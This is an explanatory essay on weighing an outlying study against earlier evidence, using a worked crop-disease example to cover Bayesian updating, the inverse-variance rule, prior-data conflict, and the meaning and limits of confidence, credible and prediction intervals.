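# Weighing an Outlying Study and the Extreme Ends of an Uncertainty Range

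## What should a surprising estimate do to a belief?

An outlying study gives an estimate far from earlier ones, even after allowing for the stated uncertainties of both. Such studies turn up wherever several teams measure the same thing, such as a physical constant, the effect of a school reform or the cost of climate change. Some contain mistakes, while others are right and the earlier studies shared an unnoticed error. When an outlying study first comes out, readers usually cannot tell which is the case, but they still have to decide how much to change their beliefs.

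Statistics has a standard formula for combining old and new results. It works well when the results roughly agree, but when they disagree badly, it gives an answer that fits neither, with more apparent certainty than the reader had before. A few terms and an example that can be worked by hand show why.

### Eight studies of a crop disease, and a ninth

Researchers can rarely measure the whole of a quantity, such as a country's crop losses, so they examine a sample and compute an *estimate*, their best single figure for the true value. A different sample would have given a somewhat different figure, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that random error, as reported by the study. Researchers calculate the standard error from their own data and assumptions, so it covers only the kinds of error that those assumptions allow for. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy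 can give very repeatable weights, with a tiny standard error, that are all two kilos too high.

Suppose eight studies estimate what percentage of a staple crop's harvest a disease destroys in a typical year. Their estimates are 1.5, 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6, 4.0 and 4.5 percent. The mean is 3, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is about 1.

If the eight studies erred independently, their errors would partly cancel in the average, and the standard error of the mean would be 1 divided by the square root of 8, or about 0.35. But the reader in this example suspects that the studies share an error. Perhaps all eight teams relied on what farmers told them, or visited the fields after the farmers had cleared the worst plants. Averaging does not reduce a shared error, however many studies there are. So this reader keeps the estimate of the true loss centred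 at 3 but widens its standard deviation to 1, which allows for a shared error of about 0.9 percentage points on top of the random one.

That belief is the *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about a quantity before seeing the new study. Here it is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with about 95 percent of its probability within two standard deviations of the centre. The reader therefore gives 95 percent probability to a loss between 1.0 and 5.0 percent.

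A ninth study now reports an estimate of 9 percent, twice the highest earlier figure, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Its 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 7.0 to 11.0 percent. Interpreting such an interval takes care, so for now we use it only to show the range the ninth team reports.

### Multiplying the prior by the likelihood

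Combining the two requires the *likelihood*, which is the probability of getting the ninth team's result for each possible true loss. An estimate of 9 percent is expected if the disease destroys 9 percent of the harvest, but requires an error six times the standard error if the disease destroys 3 percent. People often mistake the likelihood for the probability of each possible loss given the study. That probability is the *posterior*, the belief updated to include the new study, and calculating it requires multiplying the likelihood by the prior.

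The rule for the multiplication is Bayes' rule. The draft textbook *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* (2023) presents it as a reward for good prediction. Every candidate value starts with its prior probability, and gains or loses according to how well it predicted the data compared with the average candidate:

$$\text{posterior}(\theta)=\text{prior}(\theta)\times\frac{\text{probability of the data if }\theta\text{ is the true value}}{\text{probability of the data, averaged over the prior}}$$

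The table gives the height of each curve at five candidate losses in the crop example, as a fraction of that curve's peak.

| True loss (percent) | Prior | Likelihood of an estimate of 9 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.000000015 | 0.0001 |
| 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.00004 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 0.00004 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.000000015 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A loss of 6 percent scores poorly in both middle columns, but it still beats 3 and 9 by about 8,000 to 1, because each of those scores perfectly in one column and extremely badly in the other. The height of a bell curve depends on the square of the distance from its centre, so when both curves are bell-shaped, two medium-sized misses are always more likely than one big miss of the same total size. A true loss of 3 would require one miss of six standard errors, and six squared is 36. A true loss of 6 requires two misses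 of three standard errors each, and nine plus nine is only 18.

### The inverse-variance rule

The same reasoning yields a general formula. Call the centre of the prior *m* and its standard deviation *τ*; call the new estimate *x* and its standard error *s*. The most probable value θ is the one that makes the total of the squared misses as small as possible, with each miss measured in units of its own uncertainty:

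$$\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{\tau^2}+\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{s^2}$$

At the minimum the pull from each side is equal, so (θ − m)/τ² = (x − θ)/s². Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{m/\tau^2+x/s^2}{1/\tau^2+1/s^2},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+1/s^2}}$$

The square of a standard deviation is a *variance*, so the rule weights each source by the inverse of its variance. A source with half the standard error counts four times as much. Multiplying two bell curves gives another bell curve, so the most probable value is also the posterior mean.

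In the crop example, both variances are 1, so the weights are equal. The posterior mean is (3 + 9)/2 = 6, and the standard deviation is the square root of one half, about 0.71.

Scientists use the same formula to average several measurements of one quantity. *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data* (Trassinelli and Maxton, 2024) gives its two expressions as the standard method. Updating a belief with this formula treats the prior as one more measurement. When the errors are independent and the stated variances are correct, no other weighted average has a smaller variance.

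The rule also responds sensibly to the precision of the new study and to the reader's prior. If the ninth team had reported a standard error of 2, the posterior mean would have been 4.2. With a standard error of 0.5, it would have been 7.8. The prior matters just as much. A more trusting reader, who took the eight earlier studies as independent and held a prior with standard deviation 0.35, would have moved only from 3 to 3.7. Two people can therefore apply the same rule correctly to the same ninth study and end up more than two percentage points apart because they disagree about the earlier studies.

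### An answer that neither source supports

The prior's 95% interval ends at 5.0 and the ninth study's begins at 7.0, so the new best estimate of 6 lies outside both. About 86 percent of the posterior probability falls in the gap between the two intervals, a region to which the reader had assigned about 2.5 percent before the study came out.

Strangely, the reader is also supposed to be *more* certain than before. The posterior's 95% interval runs from 4.6 to 7.4, a width of 2.8 points, while the prior and the study each had a width of nearly 4. The formula for the posterior standard deviation contains τ and s but not *m* or *x*, so the standard deviation would have been 0.71 whether the ninth team had found a loss of 3 percent, in exact agreement with the earlier evidence, or 21 percent, which would have moved the posterior mean to 12.

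Trassinelli and Maxton say the drawback of the standard average is that its uncertainty doesn't reflect how widely the measurements scatter, and they show this with simulations. When they drew measurements from a bell curve centred on a true value of 1, the standard average was 1.015 with an uncertainty of 0.022. They then added a random bias to each measurement, so that the points scattered more than three times as widely as their stated errors allowed, but the uncertainty of the average stayed at 0.022. In another test, they put a single outlier at 1.5, with a small stated error, among the unbiased measurements. The average moved to 1.166 with an uncertainty of 0.019, more than eight standard errors from the true value. This last case is worrying for a reader of outlying studies because a wrong result with a small standard error gets the largest weight.

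*Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* adapts a joke from the statistician Stephen Senn in which a Bayesian, someone who reasons from priors to posteriors, expects a horse, sees a donkey, and confidently concludes that it was a mule. The textbook's own example uses counts instead of bell curves. A researcher expects about 9 percent successes, with a prior that carries the weight of 55 observations, and then sees 50 successes in 55 trials. The resulting posterior is tightly concentrated around one half. A colleague who expected about one half and saw 27 successes in 55 trials would have the same posterior, so nobody could tell from the posterior alone that the first researcher's data had conflicted with the prior.

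The blog post *horses donkies and mules* (2011) corrects the joke. In the usual telling, the Bayesian only *vaguely* expects a horse and only glimpses the donkey, but combining two vague sources would not produce a confident belief in a mule. The problem arises only when the two sources are both precise and far apart. If the crop reader's prior had a standard deviation of 3 and the ninth study a standard error of 3, the posterior mean would still be 6, but the 95% interval would run from 1.8 to 10.2, and nobody would find that odd.

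### Is the formula wrong, or the inputs?

*Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up* explains that a strict subjective Bayesian regards the mule as the only coherent answer. Anyone who truly holds that prior, and truly accepts that account of the study's errors, would contradict themselves by believing anything other than the resulting posterior. This defense is correct as far as the arithmetic goes.

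The weak point is "truly holds". A reader who meant both inputs literally should have been astonished by the ninth study. To measure that surprise, Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compare the new result with the prediction implied by the prior and the study's error. The variance of that prediction is the sum of the two variances, here 1 + 1 = 2, so the gap of 6 points is 6 divided by the square root of 2, or about 4.2 standard deviations. A gap at least that large should occur about once in 45,000 studies. Most people would sooner conclude that they had misjudged the prior or the study than accept such a coincidence.

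Gelman (2025) draws that conclusion from almost the same calculation in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*. With a prior centred on 0 and a measurement of 10, each with standard deviation 1, the textbook rule gives 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7 and no warning. Yet a disagreement this large implies that something is wrong with the model behind the prior, the model behind the data, or both. A little disagreement is normal, since the prior and the data are different sources of information.

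Gelman also points out that numbers contradict each other only when someone adds assumptions, which seems the most useful point in this literature for an ordinary reader. His example is the dispute over the "Mississippi miracle", which he does not try to settle. Reading scores among Mississippi's fourth-graders rose steeply after the state changed its education policy. There is a long record of dramatic school improvements that later turned out to be the result of selection effects and manipulated data. That record counts against Mississippi only if its policy is, in effect, another draw from the same population of reforms. The scores count in Mississippi's favour only if they measure reading without bias and would have stayed roughly flat without the policy.

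The crop example has the same structure. The eight estimates around 3 are evidence about the ninth team's result only if that team measured the same loss, in comparable places and years. The estimate of 9 is evidence for a loss near 9 only if its typical error is really 1. If we drop either assumption, the estimates no longer contradict each other and the argument for 6 no longer holds.

### Ignore it, adopt it or split the difference

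People tend to respond to the ninth study in one of three ways. Some stay at 3 and expect the study to be forgotten. Others treat the newest figure as the current state of knowledge and move to 9. The rest say the truth is probably somewhere in between. Each response is right under some assumptions, and it helps to know which ones.

Staying near 3 is right if studies like the ninth sometimes go wrong by far more than their standard errors suggest, and if the prior deserves its narrow width. If the bell curve for the study's errors is replaced with a *heavy-tailed distribution*, which gives large deviations much more probability, the posterior automatically discounts an extreme observation. Beyond some point, the further out the observation lies, the less it influences the posterior, so this reader would still update on an estimate of 5 but hardly at all on an estimate of 21. Hayashi (2021),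 in *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model*, traces the formal result to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1973.

Moving to 9 is right in the opposite case, when the study is sound and the prior was too narrow. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, calls the in-between posterior an "undesirable compromise" and holds that a conflict is properly resolved only when the conflicting prior drops out, leaving a belief consistent with the data. Gagnon assumes that the data can be trusted, and admits that this is a strong assumption. In the crop example, it might hold if the ninth team had counted diseased plants in a random sample of fields while the other eight had asked farmers. The reader put the shared error at about 0.9 points, but it would then have been more like 6.

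Splitting the difference gives 6, which is the correct answer if both widths are accurate and large errors are as rare as the bell curve implies. But under those assumptions, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 45,000 times. Averaging is much easier to defend when the disagreement is mild. If the ninth estimate had been 5, the gap would have been an unremarkable 1.4 standard deviations, and the posterior mean of 4 would have been well inside both intervals. Most new studies disagree this mildly, which is probably why averaging feels safe.

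The choice depends on which source could be badly wrong, and by how much. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, collects proofs that a posterior will reject one source as the conflict grows, but warns that these proofs don't cover models as complex as those in everyday use. A reader who suspects both sources and can't tell which is wrong has no good reason to settle on 6 either, and should split their belief between values near 3 and values near 9, with little in between.

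### What is true and what to do

Sometimes people cannot agree how likely each kind of error is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) call this condition *deep uncertainty* in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND. They use the term when experts lack, or decision-makers dispute, at least one of the following: a model of how the system works, probabilities for its key variables, and a way to value the possible outcomes. They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the definition is their own. They relate it to older ideas, including the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one can put numbers on the chances, and uncertainty, where one cannot.

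Uncertainty about an outlying study becomes deep when one expert puts the chance that it is badly wrong at one in five, another puts it at nine in ten, and neither can point to evidence that would settle the disagreement. An outlying study does not create deep uncertainty by itself, because a reader who can estimate the chance that it is badly wrong, even roughly, has an ordinary probability to work with.

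Disagreement about how to value outcomes differs from the other two kinds because it has no bearing on how much of the harvest the disease destroys. It matters for a separate question, which is how much grain an official should store. Neither the harm a 9 percent loss would do nor the expense of preparing for it changes how probable that loss is. The storage decision, however, depends on both the evidence and the consequences of storing too much or too little. An official can consistently think a loss near 3 percent is by far the most likely and still store enough grain for a 9 percent loss, if a shortage would be ruinous and storage is cheap. Lempert and colleagues make the same separation when they propose asking which actions today would serve people's long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring.

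An official who hears only the combined estimate, "6 percent, give or take 0.7", will store enough grain for losses between about 4.6 and 7.4 percent. If the eight earlier studies were right, much of that grain will sit unused, and if the ninth was right, there will not be enough.

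## What does a confidence interval tell you about the true value?

The ninth team reported a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 11.0 percent for the share of the harvest that the disease destroys. The 95 percent is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, although most people would take it as the probability that the true loss lies between 7 and 11. The reader in the crop example, who began with a prior centred on 3 and ended with a posterior centred on 6, gives that range a probability of only about 8 percent. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they differ because the 8 percent is a belief about the loss in this particular case.

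### A property of the method

The statistician Jerzy Neyman laid out the theory of confidence intervals in 1937. He defined a 95% confidence interval as one made by a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. This percentage is the procedure's *coverage*. If the ninth team repeated its survey 1,000 times with fresh samples, it would get 1,000 different intervals, and about 950 of them would contain the true loss, which stays the same throughout.

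The team has only one interval and cannot tell whether it is one of the 950 or one of the 50. Neyman asked whether the probability that the true value lies between the two limits is still 95 percent once the sample has been drawn. He wrote that "the answer is obviously in the negative" (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*). In his theory, a finished interval either contains the true value or does not. He recommended acting as if it does, because someone who always does so will be wrong only 5 percent of the time in the long run.

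Knowing that 95 percent of intervals contain the true value doesn't justify being 95 percent sure of a particular one, because the data often give some clue about whether that interval contains it. Morey and colleagues show this with an old example from the statistical literature. A submersible 10 metres long has lost contact with its support ship, and its rescue hatch is exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles float to the surface, each equally likely to have come from any point along the hull. Each bubble has an even chance of coming from either side of the hatch, so the two bubbles straddle the hatch half the time. The stretch between them is therefore a valid 50 percent confidence interval for the position of the hatch.

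If the bubbles surface half a metre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres. The interval covers only half a metre of that stretch, so the chance that it contains the hatch is about 5 percent. If the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends, and the hatch is certainly between them. The narrower the interval, the less the rescuers know about where the hatch is. The procedure is right half the time on average, but rescuers who have seen the bubbles should not be 50 percent confident in either interval.

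The ninth crop study's distance from the earlier studies is a similar clue. Suppose the true losses in a huge number of countries follow the reader's prior, and a team surveys each country with a standard error of 1. About 95 percent of the teams' intervals contain the true loss. But among the rare teams that report an estimate close to 9, only about 8 percent of the intervals do. Most of those teams surveyed countries with losses near 6 and greatly overestimated them. There are too few of these teams to affect the overall 95 percent.

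The 8 percent figure depends on the prior and on the assumption that errors are bell-shaped, and the six-point gap is a reason to doubt both. The method's 95 percent coverage is not enough to determine the right figure.

### When the two readings nearly coincide

Suppose instead that a reader knew nothing about crop diseases and gave every possible loss the same prior probability. Multiplying this flat prior by the likelihood doesn't change the likelihood's shape, so the reader's posterior is a bell curve centred on 9 with a standard deviation of 1. Its middle 95 percent runs from 7.0 to 11.0. This range is called a 95 percent *credible interval* because it holds 95 percent of the posterior, and here it has the same end points as the confidence interval.

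The prior does not have to be flat. If we keep its centre at 3 but widen its standard deviation to 5, the reader gives the range from 7 to 11 a probability of about 95 percent. That probability is 93 percent with a standard deviation of 3, 81 percent with 2, and only 8 percent with 1. The everyday reading of a confidence interval is therefore nearly right when the errors are normal, the standard error is sound, and the reader's earlier knowledge is vague compared with the new study. An outlying study rarely meets the last condition, because a reader needs fairly definite earlier evidence to call it outlying.

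For quantities other than a simple average, the match can fail even without a strong prior. Morey and colleagues examine a standard method for estimating how much of the variation in an experiment comes from differences between groups. With three groups of ten people and almost no visible difference between the groups, the method gives a 68% interval from 0 to 1 percent, which is more precise than data from thirty people can justify. If the groups look very slightly more alike, the interval contains only zero.

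The width of a confidence interval can be a misleading guide to precision. In one example, a senior researcher randomly splits the data from 50 participants into two halves and gives one to a student to analyse. The student gets 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher gets 53 ± 4. The student wants to give the narrower result more weight, as the inverse-variance rule would. But each half contains 25 people from the same experiment, so equal weights give the average of all 50, which is 52.5. The student's interval is narrower only because that half happened to vary less. Standard errors are themselves estimated from the data, and those estimates can be poor in a small study.

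Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should report credible intervals, along with the prior behind them, or else show the whole likelihood or posterior. The point about interpretation is old, though the blog post *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018) mocks the idea that a group of psychologists could discover a fundamental flaw in confidence intervals after 80 years. In 1934, at the first public discussion of the theory, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick", and Neyman himself rejected the everyday reading.

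The proposed remedy is more debatable than the diagnosis. Readers of the same crop study may hold very different priors, so no single credible interval would suit them all. An estimate with a realistic standard error at least lets each reader combine it with their own prior.

### What researchers think it means

*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of how 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities understood confidence intervals. The first-years had not yet studied statistical inference. Participants read about a fictitious professor who reports a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and then marked six statements as true or false. "False" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result. Participants were told that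 all, several or none of the statements might be correct. Hoekstra and colleagues regarded all six as false.

| Statement (paraphrased) | First-years marking it true | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with a probability of at least 95% | 51% | 32% | 38% |
| The probability that the mean is 0 is under 5% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| The hypothesis that the mean is 0 is probably wrong | 73% | 68% | 86% |
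| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| We can have 95% confidence that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 50% | 55% |
| In 95% of repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 79% | 58% |

The researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and the untrained first-years accepted 3.51. Only 3 percent of the researchers rejected all six. Researchers who rated their own statistical experience more highly did no better.

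Critics have disputed both the questions and the answer key. According to Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, the psychologists Miller and Ulrich argued that some of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) make a similar argument in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*. They compare a computed interval to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. The card has either won or lost, but its owner can still sensibly speak of the chance of a win. In their view, the claim that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being true because it comes from a population of claims of which 95 percent are true.

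Morey and colleagues reply that the same claim belongs to several populations at once. Suppose the professor's interval came from ten measurements, and someone reliable reveals that the sample overstated the true spread of the measurements by 40 percent. Among intervals from samples that overstate the spread by that much, 99.8 percent contain the true mean. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 would then have a probability of 95 percent as a member of one population and 99.8 percent as a member of the other. Morey and colleagues replace "probability" with the nonsense word "bunkiness" to show that the contradiction doesn't depend on what the word means. Their reply seems right, and the imaginary countries illustrate it for outliers. Unlike an unscratched scratch card, an estimate six points from the earlier evidence gives a clue about whether its interval contains the true value.

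García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's criticism of the survey's design is stronger. The survey had no correct statements and no "don't know" option, so it could not separate people with a wrong theory from people who were guessing. They repeated it at a university in Madrid with 313 first-years and 158 master's students, and added two statements that they considered correct. The first-years accepted correct and incorrect statements at the same rate. The master's students favoured the correct ones, and this preference was clearer when the analysis excluded answers they admitted were guesses.

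However, their replication did not include researchers, and they agree that the last statement in the table is wrong on any reading. More than half of the Dutch researchers accepted that statement, which treats the true mean as changing from one experiment to the next.

### Not all values inside are equal

Hearing "7 to 11 percent", people may picture a box in which every value is as good as any other and outside which nothing is possible. With normal errors, the likelihood of a value that lies *z* standard errors from the estimate, relative to the likelihood at the estimate itself, is

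$$e^{-z^2/2}$$

The edge of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, where the formula gives a relative likelihood of 0.15. The ninth study therefore supports a loss of 9 percent nearly seven times as strongly as a loss of 7 or 11 percent. A loss of 8 percent has a relative likelihood of 0.61. Relative likelihood declines gradually across the boundary, so a loss of 6.9 percent, just outside the interval, still has a relative likelihood of 0.11. For a reader with a flat prior, the middle third of the interval holds almost half of the posterior probability.

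Amrhein and Greenland (2022), in *Discuss practical importance of results based on interval estimates and p-value functions*, want researchers to read intervals in this graded way and call them "compatibility intervals". They start from the p-value, which for any candidate value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from that value as the study's estimate, if the value were true and all the study's assumptions held. A 95% interval contains every value with a p-value above 0.05, so it shows which values are most compatible with the data under those assumptions.

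A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits of information against a hypothesized value, about as much evidence as four heads in a row provide against a coin being fair. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) accordingly describes a 95% interval as the range of hypotheses least surprising compared with the data. Few people would be convinced by four heads in a row that a coin was crooked, so the ninth study on its own is only modest evidence against a loss of 7 percent.

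By the same measure, the ninth team's result gives about 29 bits of evidence against a true loss of 3 percent, as much as 29 heads in a row would give against a coin being fair. That holds only if the team sampled without bias and got its standard error right.

Amrhein and Greenland use the example of a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. The rate of autism was an estimated 1.61 times as high in the treated group, and the interval ran from just below 1 to almost 2.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Most of the values in the interval, including some large increases, were more compatible with the data than no difference was. But anyone who checked only whether the interval included 1 would report that the study found no association.

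According to *Down with dichotomous statistical significance* (2019), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, more than 800 people signed a comment in *Nature* in which Amrhein, Greenland and their colleague Blake McShane proposed the new name and an end to "statistical significance". In *Are confidence intervals better termed "uncertainty intervals"?*, a published debate between Gelman and Greenland, Gelman preferred "uncertainty interval" because a wider interval should mean more of whatever it is named for. Greenland objected that this name implies that the interval accounts for all the important uncertainty. For outlying studies, Greenland has the stronger argument, because the errors that matter most are often those the interval omits. Neither tested whether readers make fewer mistakes with a new name.

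### Overlap and repetition

Two studies can disagree even when their confidence intervals overlap, though people often take overlap as agreement. Suppose one team reports a loss of 3.0 percent and another 6.5, each with a standard error of 1. The intervals run from 1.0 to 5.0 and from 4.5 to 8.5, so they overlap. A better test compares the gap of 3.5 with the standard error of the difference, which is the square root of 1 + 1, or 1.41. The gap is about 2.5 times that, and if both teams were measuring the same loss, a gap that large would occur only about once in 75 pairs of studies. Overlap is even less informative when one interval is very wide. A study with an interval from 1 to 17 percent would overlap with all nine crop studies without supporting any of them.

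A second mistake is to think that if the ninth team repeated its study exactly, with a new sample of the same size from the same place, the new estimate would have a 95 percent chance of landing inside the first interval. Cumming (2006) points out that the probability is not 95 percent. The interval is designed to catch the true value, which stays fixed, but the second estimate has its own random error.

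The correct figure follows from the yardstick for differences. Let both studies have standard error *s*. The difference between their estimates then has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and the second estimate lands inside the first interval if it is less than 1.96 × *s* away:

$$P\left(|x_2-x_1|<1.96\,s\right)=P\left(|Z|<\frac{1.96}{\sqrt2}\right)=P(|Z|<1.386)\approx 0.83$$

Here *Z* is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one in six exact repeats will therefore give an estimate outside the original interval, even when both studies are flawless. To contain 95 percent of repeat estimates, the range must extend 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, standard errors either side of the original estimate. For the ninth study, that range is 6.2 to 11.8 percent. A range for a future observation, rather than for a fixed true value, is called a *prediction interval*.

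The 83 percent is an average over all the first studies that might have happened, so, like the 95 percent, it may not apply to this particular study. If the true loss is 9, a repeat of the ninth study has a 95 percent chance of landing between 7 and 11. If the true loss is 6, the chance is only 16 percent, and if it is 3, the chance is practically zero. Someone who already suspected that the ninth study's estimate was too high would not be surprised if a repeat landed well below 7.

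### When the quantity itself varies

So far, the repeat study has been in the same fields. An official usually wants to know about other places or the whole country, and the disease may really be worse in a wet valley than on a dry plain. *Between-study variation* means real differences like this, beyond random error. Even if the ninth team eliminated its random error by examining every plant in its valley, it would still learn little about the plain.

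In the standard model, the true loss in a study's region equals the national average plus a regional departure, and the study's estimate equals that true loss plus a random error. If the departure and the error are independent, their variances add. Suppose regional losses vary around the national average with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same size as the ninth study's standard error. The difference between the study's estimate of 9 and the national average then has a standard deviation of 1.41, so a 95% interval for that average should run from 6.2 to 11.8. The usual interval from 7.0 to 11.0 would contain the national average only about 83% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for a repeated study.

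A new study in a different region would have its own regional departure and random error. The difference between the two estimates would then combine four independent terms, each with variance 1, so its standard deviation would be 2. The table compares the resulting ranges.

| Type of 95% interval | What it is meant to contain | Crop example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The true loss where the ninth team worked, in 95% of repeated studies | 7.0 to 11.0 |
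| Credible interval | The middle 95% of the reader's posterior, given a prior of 3 ± 1 | 4.6 to 7.4 |
| Prediction interval, same place | The estimate from an exact repeat | 6.2 to 11.8 |
| Prediction interval, another region | The estimate from a similar study elsewhere | 5.1 to 12.9 |

The last row required an assumption about how much regions differ, because a single study cannot reveal it. An estimate of 9 could come from an unusual valley or an unlucky sample. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman, 2024) points out that someone with only one of ten studies may report a *narrower* interval than someone with all ten. The person with ten can see the studies disagree and widens the uncertainty to match, while the person with one sees no disagreement. Having less information appears to make this person more certain because they have switched, without noticing, from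 estimating the average effect to estimating the effect in one particular study.

### Evidence from 18,368 trials

To find out how much this matters in medicine, van Zwet and colleagues used the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews of medical evidence. Many of these reviews contain a *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several trials of the same treatment. The researchers included every meta-analysis with at least five suitable trials, for a total of 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses. They put the results on comparable scales, so that for numerical outcomes an effect of 1 means that the treated and untreated groups differ by one standard deviation of the outcome.

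The average effect of a treatment was modest, with a median size of 0.28. The true effect of a single treatment also varied from trial to trial, with a median standard deviation of 0.16, roughly half the size of the typical effect.

Nobody knows the true effects behind real trials, so coverage is hard to measure directly. Van Zwet and colleagues built a synthetic copy of the database, in which they knew the true effects. For each meta-analysis, they drew an average effect and an amount of between-study variation from distributions fitted to the real data. They then drew a true effect for each trial and added random error using that trial's real standard error. This let them check whether each interval contained the true effect. They tested both the usual 95% intervals and Bayesian intervals whose priors came from the fitted distributions.

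| Interval and target | Coverage, all trials | Coverage, statistically significant trials |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval, effect in that trial | 95% | 90% |
| Usual interval, average effect across similar trials | 82% | 63% |
| Bayesian interval, effect in that trial | 95% | 95% |
| Bayesian interval, average effect across similar trials | 93% | 94% |

The usual 95 percent confidence interval contains the true effect for the trial that produced it 95 percent of the time. It fails to contain the average effect across similar trials 18 percent of the time. Among statistically significant results, meaning those whose interval excludes zero, that failure rate rises to 37 percent, partly because selecting such results favours overestimates.

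Coverage in real trials may well be lower than these figures. The simulation assumes that every trial estimates its own effect without bias and reports a correct standard error, so its intervals miss only because of between-study variation and selection. The Bayesian intervals also benefited because the simulated effects came from almost the same distributions as their priors. As a check on the real data, van Zwet and colleagues compared each trial with the average of the others in its meta-analysis. The Bayesian method reduced the average squared error by 0.19, close to the 0.16 in the synthetic copy. This supports the claim that the method is more accurate, but it does not test its intervals' coverage.

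In their worked example, a single trial has an estimated effect of 0.7 and a standard error of 0.7, so the usual 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 2.1. If we allow for how much effects typically vary between studies, but not yet for how large effects typically are, the estimate of the average effect stays at 0.7 and its interval widens to run from −0.9 to 2.2.

The estimates change more when the analysis also accounts for most medical treatments having small effects. The estimate for the trial drops to 0.24, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1, and the estimate of the average effect across similar trials drops to 0.17, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.0. The probability that the effect is positive is 72 percent for the trial and 67 percent for the average.

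Moving an estimate toward what similar studies usually find is called *shrinkage*. The inverse-variance rule roughly explains the 0.24. If true effects in trials follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.5, the variance is 0.25 for this prior and 0.49 for the study. The new estimate is 0.7 × 0.25/(0.25 + 0.49), or 0.24. The estimate of the average effect shrinks further, because the trial is only indirect evidence about it.

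These medical distributions are not suitable for crop diseases. A reader of the ninth study would need evidence about how much losses differ between regions. The eight earlier studies provide some, if the reader knows their standard errors and can separate random scatter from real differences.

### What the interval leaves out

A standard confidence interval has the same limits as the standard error used to calculate it. In the debate with Gelman, Greenland lists what such an interval leaves out, including measurement error, biased selection of participants, unaccounted-for choices between models, and corrupted data. Gelman adds that true values can fall outside intervals because the model failed, as he and his colleagues found when they assessed US election polls.

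Bad data could easily have produced the ninth estimate. If farmers invited the team mainly to fields that looked sick, the average would be too high no matter how many fields the team visited.

Selective reporting can change a confidence interval's coverage even when each analysis is sound. A team that surveyed a dozen districts and published only the worst one could calculate that district's 95 percent interval correctly, but its coverage would no longer be 95 percent, because the selection favours districts where random error pushed the estimate up. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proves a related result for statistical significance. If a study had less than an even chance of reaching significance, and is considered only because it did, its 95 percent interval has coverage below 95 percent.

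A wrong model can make an interval far too narrow even when the measurements are accurate. Suppose the ninth team visited 400 fields in 20 villages and calculated its standard error of 1 as if the fields were independent. They may not be, because crop diseases spread between neighbouring fields. In the extreme case where all the fields in a village suffer the same loss, 400 fields provide no more information than 20, and the correct standard error is √20, or about 4.5. The interval would then run from 0.2 to 17.8 percent, and the ninth study would no longer conflict with the other eight.

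## How unusual is a result outside the earlier range?

The ninth team's estimate is higher than all eight earlier ones, but new studies often land outside the earlier range when nothing is wrong. Suppose a reader had no reason, before seeing the results, to expect a higher or lower figure from one crop study than from another. Each of the nine is then equally likely to give the highest estimate, so the ninth does so with probability 1/9. It gives the lowest with probability 1/9 too. It cannot do both, so it falls outside the range of the other eight with probability 2/9, or 22 percent. With *n* earlier studies, and ignoring ties, the formula is

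$$P(\text{new estimate outside the earlier range})=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

This rule works for any error distribution and needs no standard errors. With three earlier studies, the chance that a new result falls outside their range is 50 percent, and it takes 39 earlier studies to lower that to 5 percent. When studies come out one at a time, the range keeps growing. From the third crop study through the ninth, we should expect two or three to fall outside the range of all earlier ones, even if all nine teams did flawless work.

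The formula does not apply if the ninth team used a different method from the others, or if the reader heard about the study only because its result was extreme. It also ignores how far the result falls outside the earlier range. An estimate of 4.6 percent would have been the highest so far, just as 9 percent is, and the formula gives 22 percent for both.

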